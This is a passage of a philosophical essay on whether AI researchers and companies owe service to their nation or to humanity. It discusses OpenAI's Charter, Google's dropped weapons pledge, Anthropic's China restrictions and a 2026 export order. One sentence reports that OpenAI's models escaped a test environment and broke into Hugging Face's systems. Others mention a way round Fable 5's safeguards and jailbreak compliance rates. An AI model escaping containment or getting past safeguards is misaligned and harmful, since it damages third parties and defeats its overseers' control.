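In the most unusual clause of its charter, OpenAI pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The clause has no condition about nationality, so it would commit an American company to helping a careful laboratory in Paris or Shanghai build AGI first, which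 conflicts with treating AGI development as national service.

OpenAI kept a lot of discretion over its promise, since it would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and planned to settle the details case by case. But the conditions that would trigger the promise are no longer remote. If OpenAI shared Chhabra's expectation of powerful AI before January 2029, and thought that his company, Anthropic, was both ahead and careful, it would soon have to keep the promise.

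Much of OpenAI's Charter restates general duties, as a chemical company does when it promises not to poison a river. The promise to assist a rival did the most to create a new duty, because no company owes its competitors help unless it has promised it.

OpenAI also wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A company can therefore use its duty to humanity as an argument for building AGI quickly.

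### What the 2026 principles leave out

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), published five new principles under the title *Our principles*. He kept the mission of benefiting all of humanity and promised to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", but he left out the fiduciary duty and the promise to assist a rival. Desmarais (2026) also noted in a Euronews comparison, *OpenAI just changed its principles*, that OpenAI no longer mentions stepping aside.

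The nearest replacement is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" until they have solved serious safety problems. Such collaboration could be valuable, but he does not promise to stop competing. He promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but the same post does not explain why two of the Charter's main commitments are missing.

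The change has a reasonable defence, though Altman did not make it. He thinks the worst outcome is that a handful of companies control superintelligence, and he wants to spread powerful AI widely instead. If the two leading projects joined forces, as the Charter envisages, they would concentrate power. The promise to assist a rival therefore conflicts with the promise not to concentrate power, and Altman may have had good grounds for preferring the second. But the Charter is still on the website with both promises in it. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work.

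### Who can claim a breach

A promise usually has a promisee, who can complain if it is broken or release the promisor from it. The farmer in Malawi has probably never heard of the Charter, and nobody asked her whether OpenAI could drop part of it. Altman's fifth principle, "adaptability", is that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions. A pledge that its maker can revise at will is more like a commitment to oneself than a promise to someone else.

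OpenAI made some firmer commitments so that it could change its structure. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Such a corporation must consider interests besides those of its shareholders, but its board decides how much weight to give them (Claims Journal, 2026). The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change, but they agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

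According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit. In OpenAI's case, these are "all of humanity". So the farmer does have someone to act for her, an official elected by the voters of a state with about a million people.

The commitments are substantial. On safety and security decisions, the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. The company must also use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, so Altman cannot replace them simply by publishing a blog post. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI must publish the Charter and report every year on its progress towards the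 mission, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. A court might still struggle to decide when a rival is "close" to AGI.

OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters in California, and the preamble emphasizes the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state. An elected official can properly bargain for the voters. But the bargain is a small example of Goodin's worry about dividing responsibility for people among states, because the officials who can enforce a promise to humanity have their own constituents to look after.

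Enforcement has been weak so far. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it for breach of charitable trust. After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) notes that they never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, an accountability scholar cited in Fortune (2026), expects it to be hard to hold the boards responsible for safety because neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety. The agreements with the two states partly address this concern, but only if someone monitors compliance.

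Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, examined the nonprofit's oversight of the company in September. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit has its own staff to do this work. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group could not establish whether the safety committee had known about earlier warning signs or had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also asked OpenAI to explain how it would carry out its promise to assist a rival. However, the group reports that the committee's chair testified to two formal requests to delay a model, which the company did not resist. This testimony is the best evidence that OpenAI's duty to humanity has changed what it does.

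Outsiders have even less power to enforce the promises of some other companies. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation defines its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. But Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general represents humanity in its affairs. Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the board balances its obligations.

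### Serving humanity from a home country

Even an enforceable promise would not cancel an earlier national duty. Someone who owes his sister money still owes it after promising the same money to charity. So if Karp and Zamiska are right that technology companies owe the state a debt, OpenAI's Charter did not cancel it.

American law gave OpenAI the status and tax advantages of a charity so that it could pursue a mission for all of humanity. If that help created a debt to the country, the obvious way to repay it is to carry out the mission. This argument doesn't cover other help that OpenAI received, such as decades of public research, and it doesn't apply to an ordinary company like Google.

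OpenAI thinks it can serve both humanity and the United States. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI writes that "our duty is to all of humanity", so its interests are broader than those of any one government. It adds that it has a "practical and civic reason" to work with American institutions because the United States is its home jurisdiction. That reason is much milder than the affirmative obligation in *The Technological Republic*.

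OpenAI accepts most of the authority premise. It thinks accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, and that unaccountable regimes and "a small group of private actors" should not. In its view, decisions about force and intrusions on privacy belong to governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law. OpenAI keeps the right to refuse some uses, including mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without appropriate human judgement. Its duty to humanity therefore limits how it may serve the state but does not prevent it from doing so.

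The limits favour Americans, however. OpenAI's ban on mass domestic surveillance covers only a government's surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. It would not stop an American agency from using the technology to watch millions of Kenyans in Kenya. OpenAI justifies the ban by saying that domestic surveillance undermines democratic institutions. That is a good reason for an American citizen to care most about domestic surveillance, but a strange one for a trustee of humanity. Foreigners do get some protection, since OpenAI also refuses to support war crimes and gross violations of human rights. But OpenAI's limits could still allow lawful spying on them, and the government that OpenAI trusts to decide is accountable to voters who are not being watched.

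OpenAI reconciles its two commitments by arguing that if authoritarian states have advanced AI and democracies lack it, the balance of power could shift against human rights everywhere. Aschenbrenner relied on the same claim. If it is right, OpenAI will rarely have to choose between the two commitments.

If a careful foreign laboratory were a year from AGI, the clause on rivals in OpenAI's Charter would have OpenAI help it, but a duty to withhold technology from other countries could forbid that help. OpenAI could not then keep both commitments, and its national security principles contain no rule for choosing between them.

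Anthropic's corporate purpose is similarly in tension with Chhabra's Senate testimony. The company showed that its limits are real when it refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models, and the Defense Department labelled it a "supply-chain risk" for refusing. But its limit on surveillance, like OpenAI's, applied to surveillance inside the United States.

### Google's weapons pledge and its staff

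Google's pledge was narrower and easier to check. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, and at least 12 resigned. Google then let the contract expire and promised not to develop weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Palantir took over Maven, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

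In February 2025 Google removed both promises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, co-wrote a blog post that justified the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". A pledge not to build weapons matters most when competitors are building them, so the timing was revealing. Google's leaders had accepted the service argument's premise about adversaries, or at least found in it a respectable reason for the change.

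Some of their employees disagreed. On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work for the Pentagon, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signatories were well under 1 per cent of Google's workforce, but many worked at DeepMind. They argued that Google cannot see how its models are used on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet, so it could not enforce any limits it negotiated and the only safe course was to refuse.

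Google signed the contract the same day. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* describes terms that allow "any lawful government purpose" and give Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The contract states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks this wording has no legal weight, because using the system in those ways would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

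A week later, DeepMind staff in London sought union recognition. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members there backed the bid, which would cover around 1,000 people. Only existing union members voted, so the result is poor evidence of what most staff think. The members wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries using its AI, restore the weapons pledge and set up an independent ethics body. They also asked for an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

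Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public conciliation service. A spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (AFP, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*), although the staff's main complaint was about none of these. By 1 December, an election was approaching for about 1,200 London staff, and management was still arguing that bargaining could not extend to which contracts and technologies people work on (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). If that argument succeeds, the staff could win the vote and still have no say over the pledge.

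### What the pledge means for employees

A researcher might turn down a better-paid job because her company has promised to benefit all of humanity. The promise doesn't bind her the way it binds the company, since nobody can make promises on someone else's behalf without their agreement. If your employer pledges its profits to flood victims, you don't owe them your salary. She may have made the promise her own, for example by repeating it to people she recruited, but otherwise her duties to humanity are the same as before she was hired.

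She does gain a claim against the company. It encouraged her to rely on its promise, and she gave something up because she believed it. If the company then drops the promise, she can reasonably say that it misled her, and it loses much of its right to ask for her loyalty. Her colleague also can't tell her that she signed up for national service. He can still argue that she owes it as a citizen, but he can't use her contract to support that argument.

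Sofia Liguori, an Italian engineer, acted on a similar disappointment. She joined DeepMind in London in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) reports that she left in October 2026 over Google's military contracts. She told colleagues that AI which cuts waste and benefits humanity belongs to "a fantasy world", and that companies are racing to develop something else. Her objection goes beyond the broken weapons pledge, because she no longer believes the technology will do more good than harm.

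Liguori also made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contract that bans staff for life from disparaging the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google will ease the terms for new employees, and Steinhorn writes that it is also looking at amending existing contracts. The clause matters for promises to humanity because employees are usually the first to find out that a company has broken one, and neither an attorney general nor a farmer in Malawi can complain about a breach they don't know about.

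### Marketing and democratic authority

Many people think these pledges are simply marketing. The Decoder suggested that Altman's 2026 principles were probably in part a response to criticism of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. The timing of the pledges supports the suspicion. When OpenAI promised to assist a rival, nobody was close to AGI and the promise required no sacrifice. OpenAI dropped it from its principles once several rivals were serious competitors. OpenAI's early filings also described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which it could hardly write now.

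An advertisement can also be a promise, as a money-back guarantee is. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, and a noble purpose helps to attract them. If the pledge worked as marketing, people relied on it, and that is a reason to hold the company to it. A fairer test of sincerity is whether a company has ever given something up to keep its pledge. Google gave up Project Maven, though that contract was worth only a few million dollars. OpenAI's safety committee delayed two models, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon business. This evidence suggests that the pledges have some effect, but that it weakens as the money at stake and the political pressure grow.

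A defender of the service argument could accept that the pledges are sincere and still object to them. No voter chose Altman, and he can rewrite his company's principles at any time. If his opinion about what benefits humanity could block an elected government, a few executives would have a veto over national defence. The Pentagon argued along these lines in its dispute with Anthropic, saying that commercial companies should not dictate how the military uses their products in wartime. OpenAI agrees with much of this argument and says that it is "not elected".

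This is a good argument against letting companies control what governments do, but a company that declines a contract does not control the government, which can buy from another supplier. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. But if every company able to build the most advanced models refused at once, together they would have a veto. Congress could then debate the matter and pass a law, which would be more democratic than a classified contract. The government can also act alone, as it did in June 2026, when an export-control order aimed at foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

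Elected officials have a better claim than executives to speak for Americans, but not for Kenyans, who can vote for neither the President nor the board of OpenAI. Overruling a company's pledge therefore does not give humanity a representative, and it may remove one of the few limits on what Americans do to everybody else. Altman would need a mandate from the world's people to decide for them how to use AGI, and nobody has given him one. But neither he nor the researcher needs a mandate to refuse work that would endanger those people.

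## Researchers and users who are not citizens

The researcher in California probably works with people from other countries. Suppose one of them is an engineer from Hyderabad who does the same job on a temporary work visa. Her senior colleague's argument that she should help her country win fits him badly, because its premises about debt and authority depend on citizenship. He went to school at India's expense and cannot vote in American elections.

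### Who builds American AI

Many people in American AI are in a position similar to his, but it is hard to say exactly how many because companies rarely publish their researchers' nationalities. The figures come from conference papers, leaked lists and surveys of the wider workforce.

The best count of leading AI researchers uses NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 conference. Of these, 57 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 13 per cent in the United States. By 2025, 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, which had been well ahead three years earlier.

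Most researchers working in America started elsewhere. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) revisits a 2019 sample in which only 31 per cent of those at American institutions had taken their first degree in the country. By 2022, 38 per cent of top researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Ma and Yang, who continued the same series of studies, found that the Chinese share had risen another four points in 2025, so it is now probably about 42 per cent.

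Figures for individual companies vary widely. When Meta opened its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, it named 11 new researchers, all of them immigrants and seven born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). But The Economist found that only 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Chinese degree, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作*). Across Silicon Valley's technology industry, roughly 70 per cent of college-educated workers were born abroad, according to Lawfare.

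Many of these people have since become Americans, and the service argument applies fully to them. The share who are still foreign citizens is smaller, but nobody seems to know how large it is. EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that people on the main visa for skilled workers make up 4.3 per cent of the American AI workforce, but that figure excludes students and permanent residents.

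Even so, the figures are a problem for the debt premise, which implies that about four in ten of the leading researchers in America owe something to China. Karp and Zamiska could answer that a dictatorship has no right to call in such a debt. That answer does not cover the engineer from Hyderabad, because India is a democracy, and an Indian minister could give him the senior colleague's speech almost word for word. He probably owes something to America as well, since nearly four in five new H-1B holders in AI finished their education at American universities. The service argument gives no way to decide which debt comes first.

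### An "adversarial" nation

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic announced the ban on Chinese-owned customers that Chhabra later mentioned to the Senate. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic explained that Chinese firms had been getting access through subsidiaries abroad. It argued that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever the people in them prefer. It also worried that such firms would use its Claude models to train competing ones.

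The rule restricts access to Claude based on who owns a company, rather than on its employees' citizenship. A Chinese citizen who works for a French bank in Paris can use Claude, while a French engineer at a Chinese-owned start-up there cannot. But the announcement also referred to "adversarial nations like China", and said that responsible AI companies should ensure their technology serves "US and allied strategic interests".

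Yao Shunyu, a theoretical physicist who had joined Anthropic the previous October, resigned fifteen days later. In a post on his website, *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) wrote that about 40 per cent of his reason for leaving was what he called Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially the recent one. He believed most of his colleagues would disagree with calling China an adversarial nation, but he saw no way to stay. Most of the other 60 per cent involved internal information that he could not disclose.

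Yao is only one person, and he estimated that the statements were less than half of his reason for leaving. He also moved to Google DeepMind, whose American parent had dropped its pledge against weapons work seven months earlier. He objected to how his former employer described a country, but he was still willing to build AGI for an American company, so the United States lost very little.

Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten were at Chinese ones. Most stayed even though, in those years, many Chinese researchers waited months for visa renewals and prosecutors brought a series of espionage-related cases, many of which collapsed.

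Still, the announcement bears on who AGI is for. Anthropic's legal purpose is to benefit humanity, while the announcement named the United States, its allies and "democratic interests". These are compatible if keeping AI away from authoritarian armies is good for everyone, including Chinese people. Chhabra's testimony distinguished governments from their people, but the September announcement included only a brief remark about individuals' preferences. A researcher who had joined to benefit humanity could reasonably think that the company had narrowed its promise without telling him.

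### The order of 12 June 2026

Nine months later the American government imposed a restriction on Anthropic itself. On 9 June 2026 the company had released Fable 5, a version of its most advanced model with safeguards against uses such as hacking. A small group of customers had Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Late on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026).

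The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

Export controls usually work through published rules that bar companies from sending certain goods to certain countries without a licence. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but it had never sent one that covered all foreigners.

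The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign staff in California, because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". An engineer from Hyderabad who had spent a year training Mythos 5 would therefore have needed a licence to ask it a question, while an American intern who had started that week would not.

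The export regulations normally exclude permanent residents and refugees from the term "foreign person". Under that definition, a Chinese physicist with a green card would have kept her access, while a British colleague on a work visa would have lost his. Anthropic, however, described the order as covering "any foreign national" in its public *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

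Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert quoted by the Miami Herald said the department had never used it. The second is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

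It is doubtful that those powers stretched far enough. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

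### Danger and nationality

A defender of the order can argue that every state restricts dangerous exports and that cosmopolitans should welcome this. The argument has considerable force. If a model could help criminals shut down hospitals, people in Malawi are safer when fewer people have it, and denying them access may be the best way to protect them.

But on that reasoning, access should depend on how dangerous a person is likely to be, and nationality is a poor guide to that. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An American criminal could have used the same method without needing a licence. The order also covered the British government's AI Security Institute, which had helped test those safeguards before the launch. Kahn (2026)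 reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, mocked the idea of selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from American models.

The defender's best answer is that police can arrest the man in Ohio but cannot easily reach one abroad, which is a real reason to treat foreigners in other countries differently. It doesn't justify excluding the engineer from Hyderabad, whom police in California can arrest as easily as anyone else. The worry about him has to be espionage, which is a reasonable concern, since the Los Alamos spy Klaus Fuchs was German by birth. Officials usually address it by checking people individually, though they can get that wrong too, as the invented dossier on Joseph Rotblat shows.

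The order was also short-lived and did not establish a settled doctrine. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July.

I put more weight on the order in which officials restored access to the models than on their first letter, which they seem to have written in a hurry. With two weeks to think, they started with American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, including the foreigners who worked there. The rest of the world then got Fable 5, the version with safeguards, while Anthropic could release Mythos 5 only to American organisations. In practice, officials favoured American institutions over American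 citizens. A British engineer at an American power company was among the first to regain access, while a hospital in Malawi with the same vulnerable software could not get Mythos 5 at all.

### What the engineer from Hyderabad owes

The shared-good premise holds up best, because it does not really depend on citizenship. The engineer is protected by the same air defences as his neighbours and pays the same taxes. If that protection gives people a duty to contribute, he has one too. But Goodin's point about conscription suggests a limit, since it would be odd if the state could not draft the engineer but could still tell him he was morally bound to enlist.

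Klosko's requirement of fair shares also matters. Eighteen days without a model breaches it only slightly, but a national AGI project that used foreign researchers' work and then permanently denied them access to the result would breach it seriously.

A weaker form of the authority premise still holds. While he lives in America, the engineer should obey American law, including a lawful export order, as any visitor should. But Karp and Zamiska ask engineers to build what the government wants and argue about it as voters, and he cannot vote. Even the duty to obey mostly does not apply to users abroad. Under the all-affected principle, people whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and none of the foreigners who lost access in June had one. Defenders can correctly reply that no government lets foreigners vote on its security, but this is a good reason why foreigners have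 no duty to serve that government.

The engineer may also leave, and defenders often answer any complaint from foreign staff by pointing this out, including complaints from those in London who objected to American military work. This is partly fair, since Yao found a new job in ten days, but someone whose visa depends on his employer may have to leave the country if he cannot find another sponsor. The freedom to leave also weakens the service argument. When the Californian researcher considers moving to a drug start-up, her colleague tells her she would be letting her country down. If the engineer can fly home without letting anyone down, he never had a duty to take part, and he owed his employer only the work in his contract.

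In Aschenbrenner's version of a national AGI project, the core team would have less freedom to quit, so officials would have to either bind foreign researchers to a country that is not theirs or manage without them. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would send many Chinese-born researchers home. Ma and Yang's figures are from 2025, so they cannot show whether he was right.

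The adversary premise does not refer to citizens. The engineer may fear a Chinese victory as much as any Californian does, and help for that reason. The premise is much harder to put to a Chinese citizen in the same office. If the colleague making the appeal thinks national ties create special duties, as Miller does, he has to accept that she has such duties to people in China, whatever she thinks of their government. If he thinks they don't, he can't appeal to such duties with the Californian either. He can still tell the Chinese researcher that an American lead would be better for her parents in Chengdu as well. That is an argument about everyone's interests, and she would want to know how he can be so sure.

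## The reply that democracies must lead

The colleague told the Chinese researcher that an American lead would be better for her parents in Chengdu too. He was relying on the democratic-lead argument that democracies must reach AGI first because that is the best available outcome for everyone. Suppose he now makes the full case to her.

Defenders of national AGI development reply to cosmopolitans that somebody is going to build AGI. If every American laboratory closed tomorrow, the Chinese ones would carry on, so American researchers can only help decide who has it first. If an autocracy has it first, its rulers might stay in power for good. Dictators have always depended on police officers, censors and soldiers, some of whom refuse when the orders get bad enough, and machines would not refuse. The same rulers could sell the machines to other dictators and threaten any country that had nothing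 to match them. Elected leaders might want to do the same things, but voters can throw them out, judges can overrule them and reporters can find out what they are hiding. On this view, someone who cares about people everywhere should help the democracies to lead.

The democratic-lead argument makes the state a trustee that would hold AGI for the benefit of everyone alive, which changes the researcher's duty. For Karp and Zamiska, the researcher owes the state a debt, as you owe your grocer for last week's shopping even if he is going to spend the money on drink. Under the democratic-lead argument, helping the state is more like giving to a relief agency that sends blankets to people who have lost their homes. You should stop giving if the agency starts selling the blankets, and a researcher likewise has reason to help the state only while it serves everybody.

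### From the entente to the coalition

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an early version of this reply in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, by securing its own supply of chips, building bigger models quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use the lead to achieve military superiority. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support, until even its worst adversaries did better by giving up the competition. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark quotes and attacks the passage because he expects both sides in such a race to lose control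 of what they build.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a similar case in The Washington Post that July, according to Ma's (2024) Fortune article, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. He saw a choice between AI that America and its allies spread widely and AI that authoritarian states use to cement their power, with "no third option". He thought the nations and technologists in the lead had a responsibility to choose, so he based this duty on their lead rather than on any debt. By December the idea had backing well beyond the AI companies. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI.

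*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, gives the fullest account of the danger. It describes AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei worried about armies of autonomous drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda fitted to each person, and strategic advice better than any statesman's. He also thought a lead might grow by itself once each generation of AI helps to build the next, so whoever reached that stage first might be impossible to catch.

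Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, America tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, America does nothing and the two countries are about level. The paper also makes a safety argument that should interest people in every country. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and under a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. That is a good reason for a Kenyan to prefer American models on the open market. But the compliance rates measure whether a model refuses criminals, and we can infer little from them about whether its makers could lose control of it.

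A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out terms for the entente. Members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and coordinate their safety rules. The five texts differ a good deal in the benefits they propose for the rest of the world and the obligations they propose for the democracies.

| Text | What other countries would get | Limits on the democracies' own use |
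|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | A growing share of the benefits, in exchange for supporting the coalition | None in the passage on the coalition |
| Altman, July 2024 | Access to AI, a role for the global south in setting norms, and perhaps a fund to help build computing capacity | None on military or police use |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Protection from autocracies, with Ukraine and Taiwan as priorities | No mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and great caution over autonomous weapons |
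| Anthropic, May 2026 | American AI as an export | None |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Faster economic gains for members, help for developing countries, and membership for any state that meets the standards | No autonomous weapons at home, tighter rules on bulk data, and weapons that obey courts and senior officers |

The offers usually require countries to back the coalition, accept its rules or buy its products to receive the benefits, whereas a trustee asks for nothing in return for what it holds on the beneficiaries' behalf. "Chips for Peace", a proposal published by the Institute for Law & AI, comes closer to a trust. America and its allies would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI and to sharing the benefits, especially with states that would otherwise miss out.

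Anthropic's May proposals would also require little of most researchers. The company wanted better enforcement of chip controls, action against copying and more exports of American AI. The Californian could support all of these while working at her drug start-up. They amount to a duty to withhold and do not require her to take part.

### People without a vote

Amodei writes that the Chinese people would suffer most from their government's use of AI, and that they have no voice in what it does. The farmer in Malawi has no voice in Beijing or Washington. Under the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests are at stake, neither government is entitled to decide for her whether to build AGI.

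Taken literally, the principle is too strong. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, it affects borrowers in Mexico, but hardly anyone thinks Mexicans should help choose its governors. A more plausible version gives people a stronger claim to a say in a decision the more they stand to lose from it and the less they can otherwise protect themselves. Mexico's central bank can respond to a rate increase, but Malawi's government can do nothing about a system that escapes control in Virginia, and the farmer's life is at stake. So if any foreigner has a claim to a say in an American decision, she does.

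A defender can answer that beneficiaries often have no vote. An orphan doesn't elect the trustee of her inheritance, and would probably choose badly. That is true, but a court can remove the trustee if he spends the money on his own children, and no one could remove the United States on behalf of foreigners. Colonial powers made the same comparison. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations described the government of certain peoples as "a sacred trust of civilisation", on the ground that those peoples could not yet stand by themselves. The Covenant still required the ruling powers to report every year to an outside commission, whereas each nation in Amodei's coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs.

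The defender's better answer is that democratic institutions protect foreigners indirectly. American reporters exposed the massacre at My Lai, and opposition at home helped end the war in Vietnam. A Chinese reporter with a similar story would have had nowhere to print it. But American troops stayed in Vietnam for more than three years after the story appeared, and protection that slow would do little against a technology that could do its damage within months.

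The proposed limits also don't help foreigners much. Amodei wants to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States because nothing could justify using them against Americans, but he accepts their use against foreign adversaries. He rules out domestic surveillance entirely, but not foreign surveillance. However, he suggests that the world might treat some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI as a crime against humanity. That would protect Kenyans too if it applied to democracies as well as their enemies.

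### Repression at home and aggression abroad

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in the American left-wing magazine Current Affairs as a reply to Amodei's January essay, mainly objects that he sorts countries by the wrong feature. It argues that autocracy concerns how a government treats its own people, while the threat to other countries depends on how aggressive the government is, and it considers America far more aggressive than China. The magazine cites the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 11 September 2001, and, under President Trump, the seizure of Venezuela's president and threats to take Greenland by force.

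The distinction is sound, and it weakens the argument. In the earlier numerical example, racing was good for foreigners only if the democracy's victory would spare them domination, and elections at home don't show that it would. A Venezuelan might reasonably think that American voters have done very little to protect him.

But Current Affairs claims too much when it calls China the more trustworthy of the two. China also invaded Vietnam, in 1979. It has been much weaker than the United States for most of the period, and its behaviour while others could restrain it is poor evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage. America's record is better evidence, because the United States had no serious rival for years after 1991, but that record is hardly reassuring. Repression at home is also harder to separate from aggression abroad when governments sell their methods. Anthropic says that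 Chinese exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

A more basic problem is that the distinction gives a cosmopolitan no reason to dismiss the danger. Current Affairs asks, from a patriot's standpoint, why the United States should fear a government that represses only its own people. A cosmopolitan has to count 1.4 billion Chinese people the same as anyone else, so she must regard permanent repression in China as a very large harm even if no Chinese soldier ever crosses a border. On this point the democratic-lead argument gives more weight to the researcher's parents in Chengdu than its critics do.

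It is much less clear that an American lead would help them. In Anthropic's better future, China reaches the level of the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, so the police in Chengdu would get their new tools a year or two later. Those police already have facial recognition, and Amodei concedes that AI-enabled tyranny may be the default outcome within China. The lead would help the parents more if the coalition used it to extract better treatment for them. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the 2024 essay, highlights his hope that AI could also defeat censorship in autocracies and so help to democratize them. That might work. Meanwhile the coalition would be making life outside it less and less attractive, as Amodei puts it, and the parents would suffer some of that hardship because of a government they never chose. They should not have to wait for the Communist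 Party to change its position before they can get a cancer drug designed by an American AI.

### A club that writes the rules

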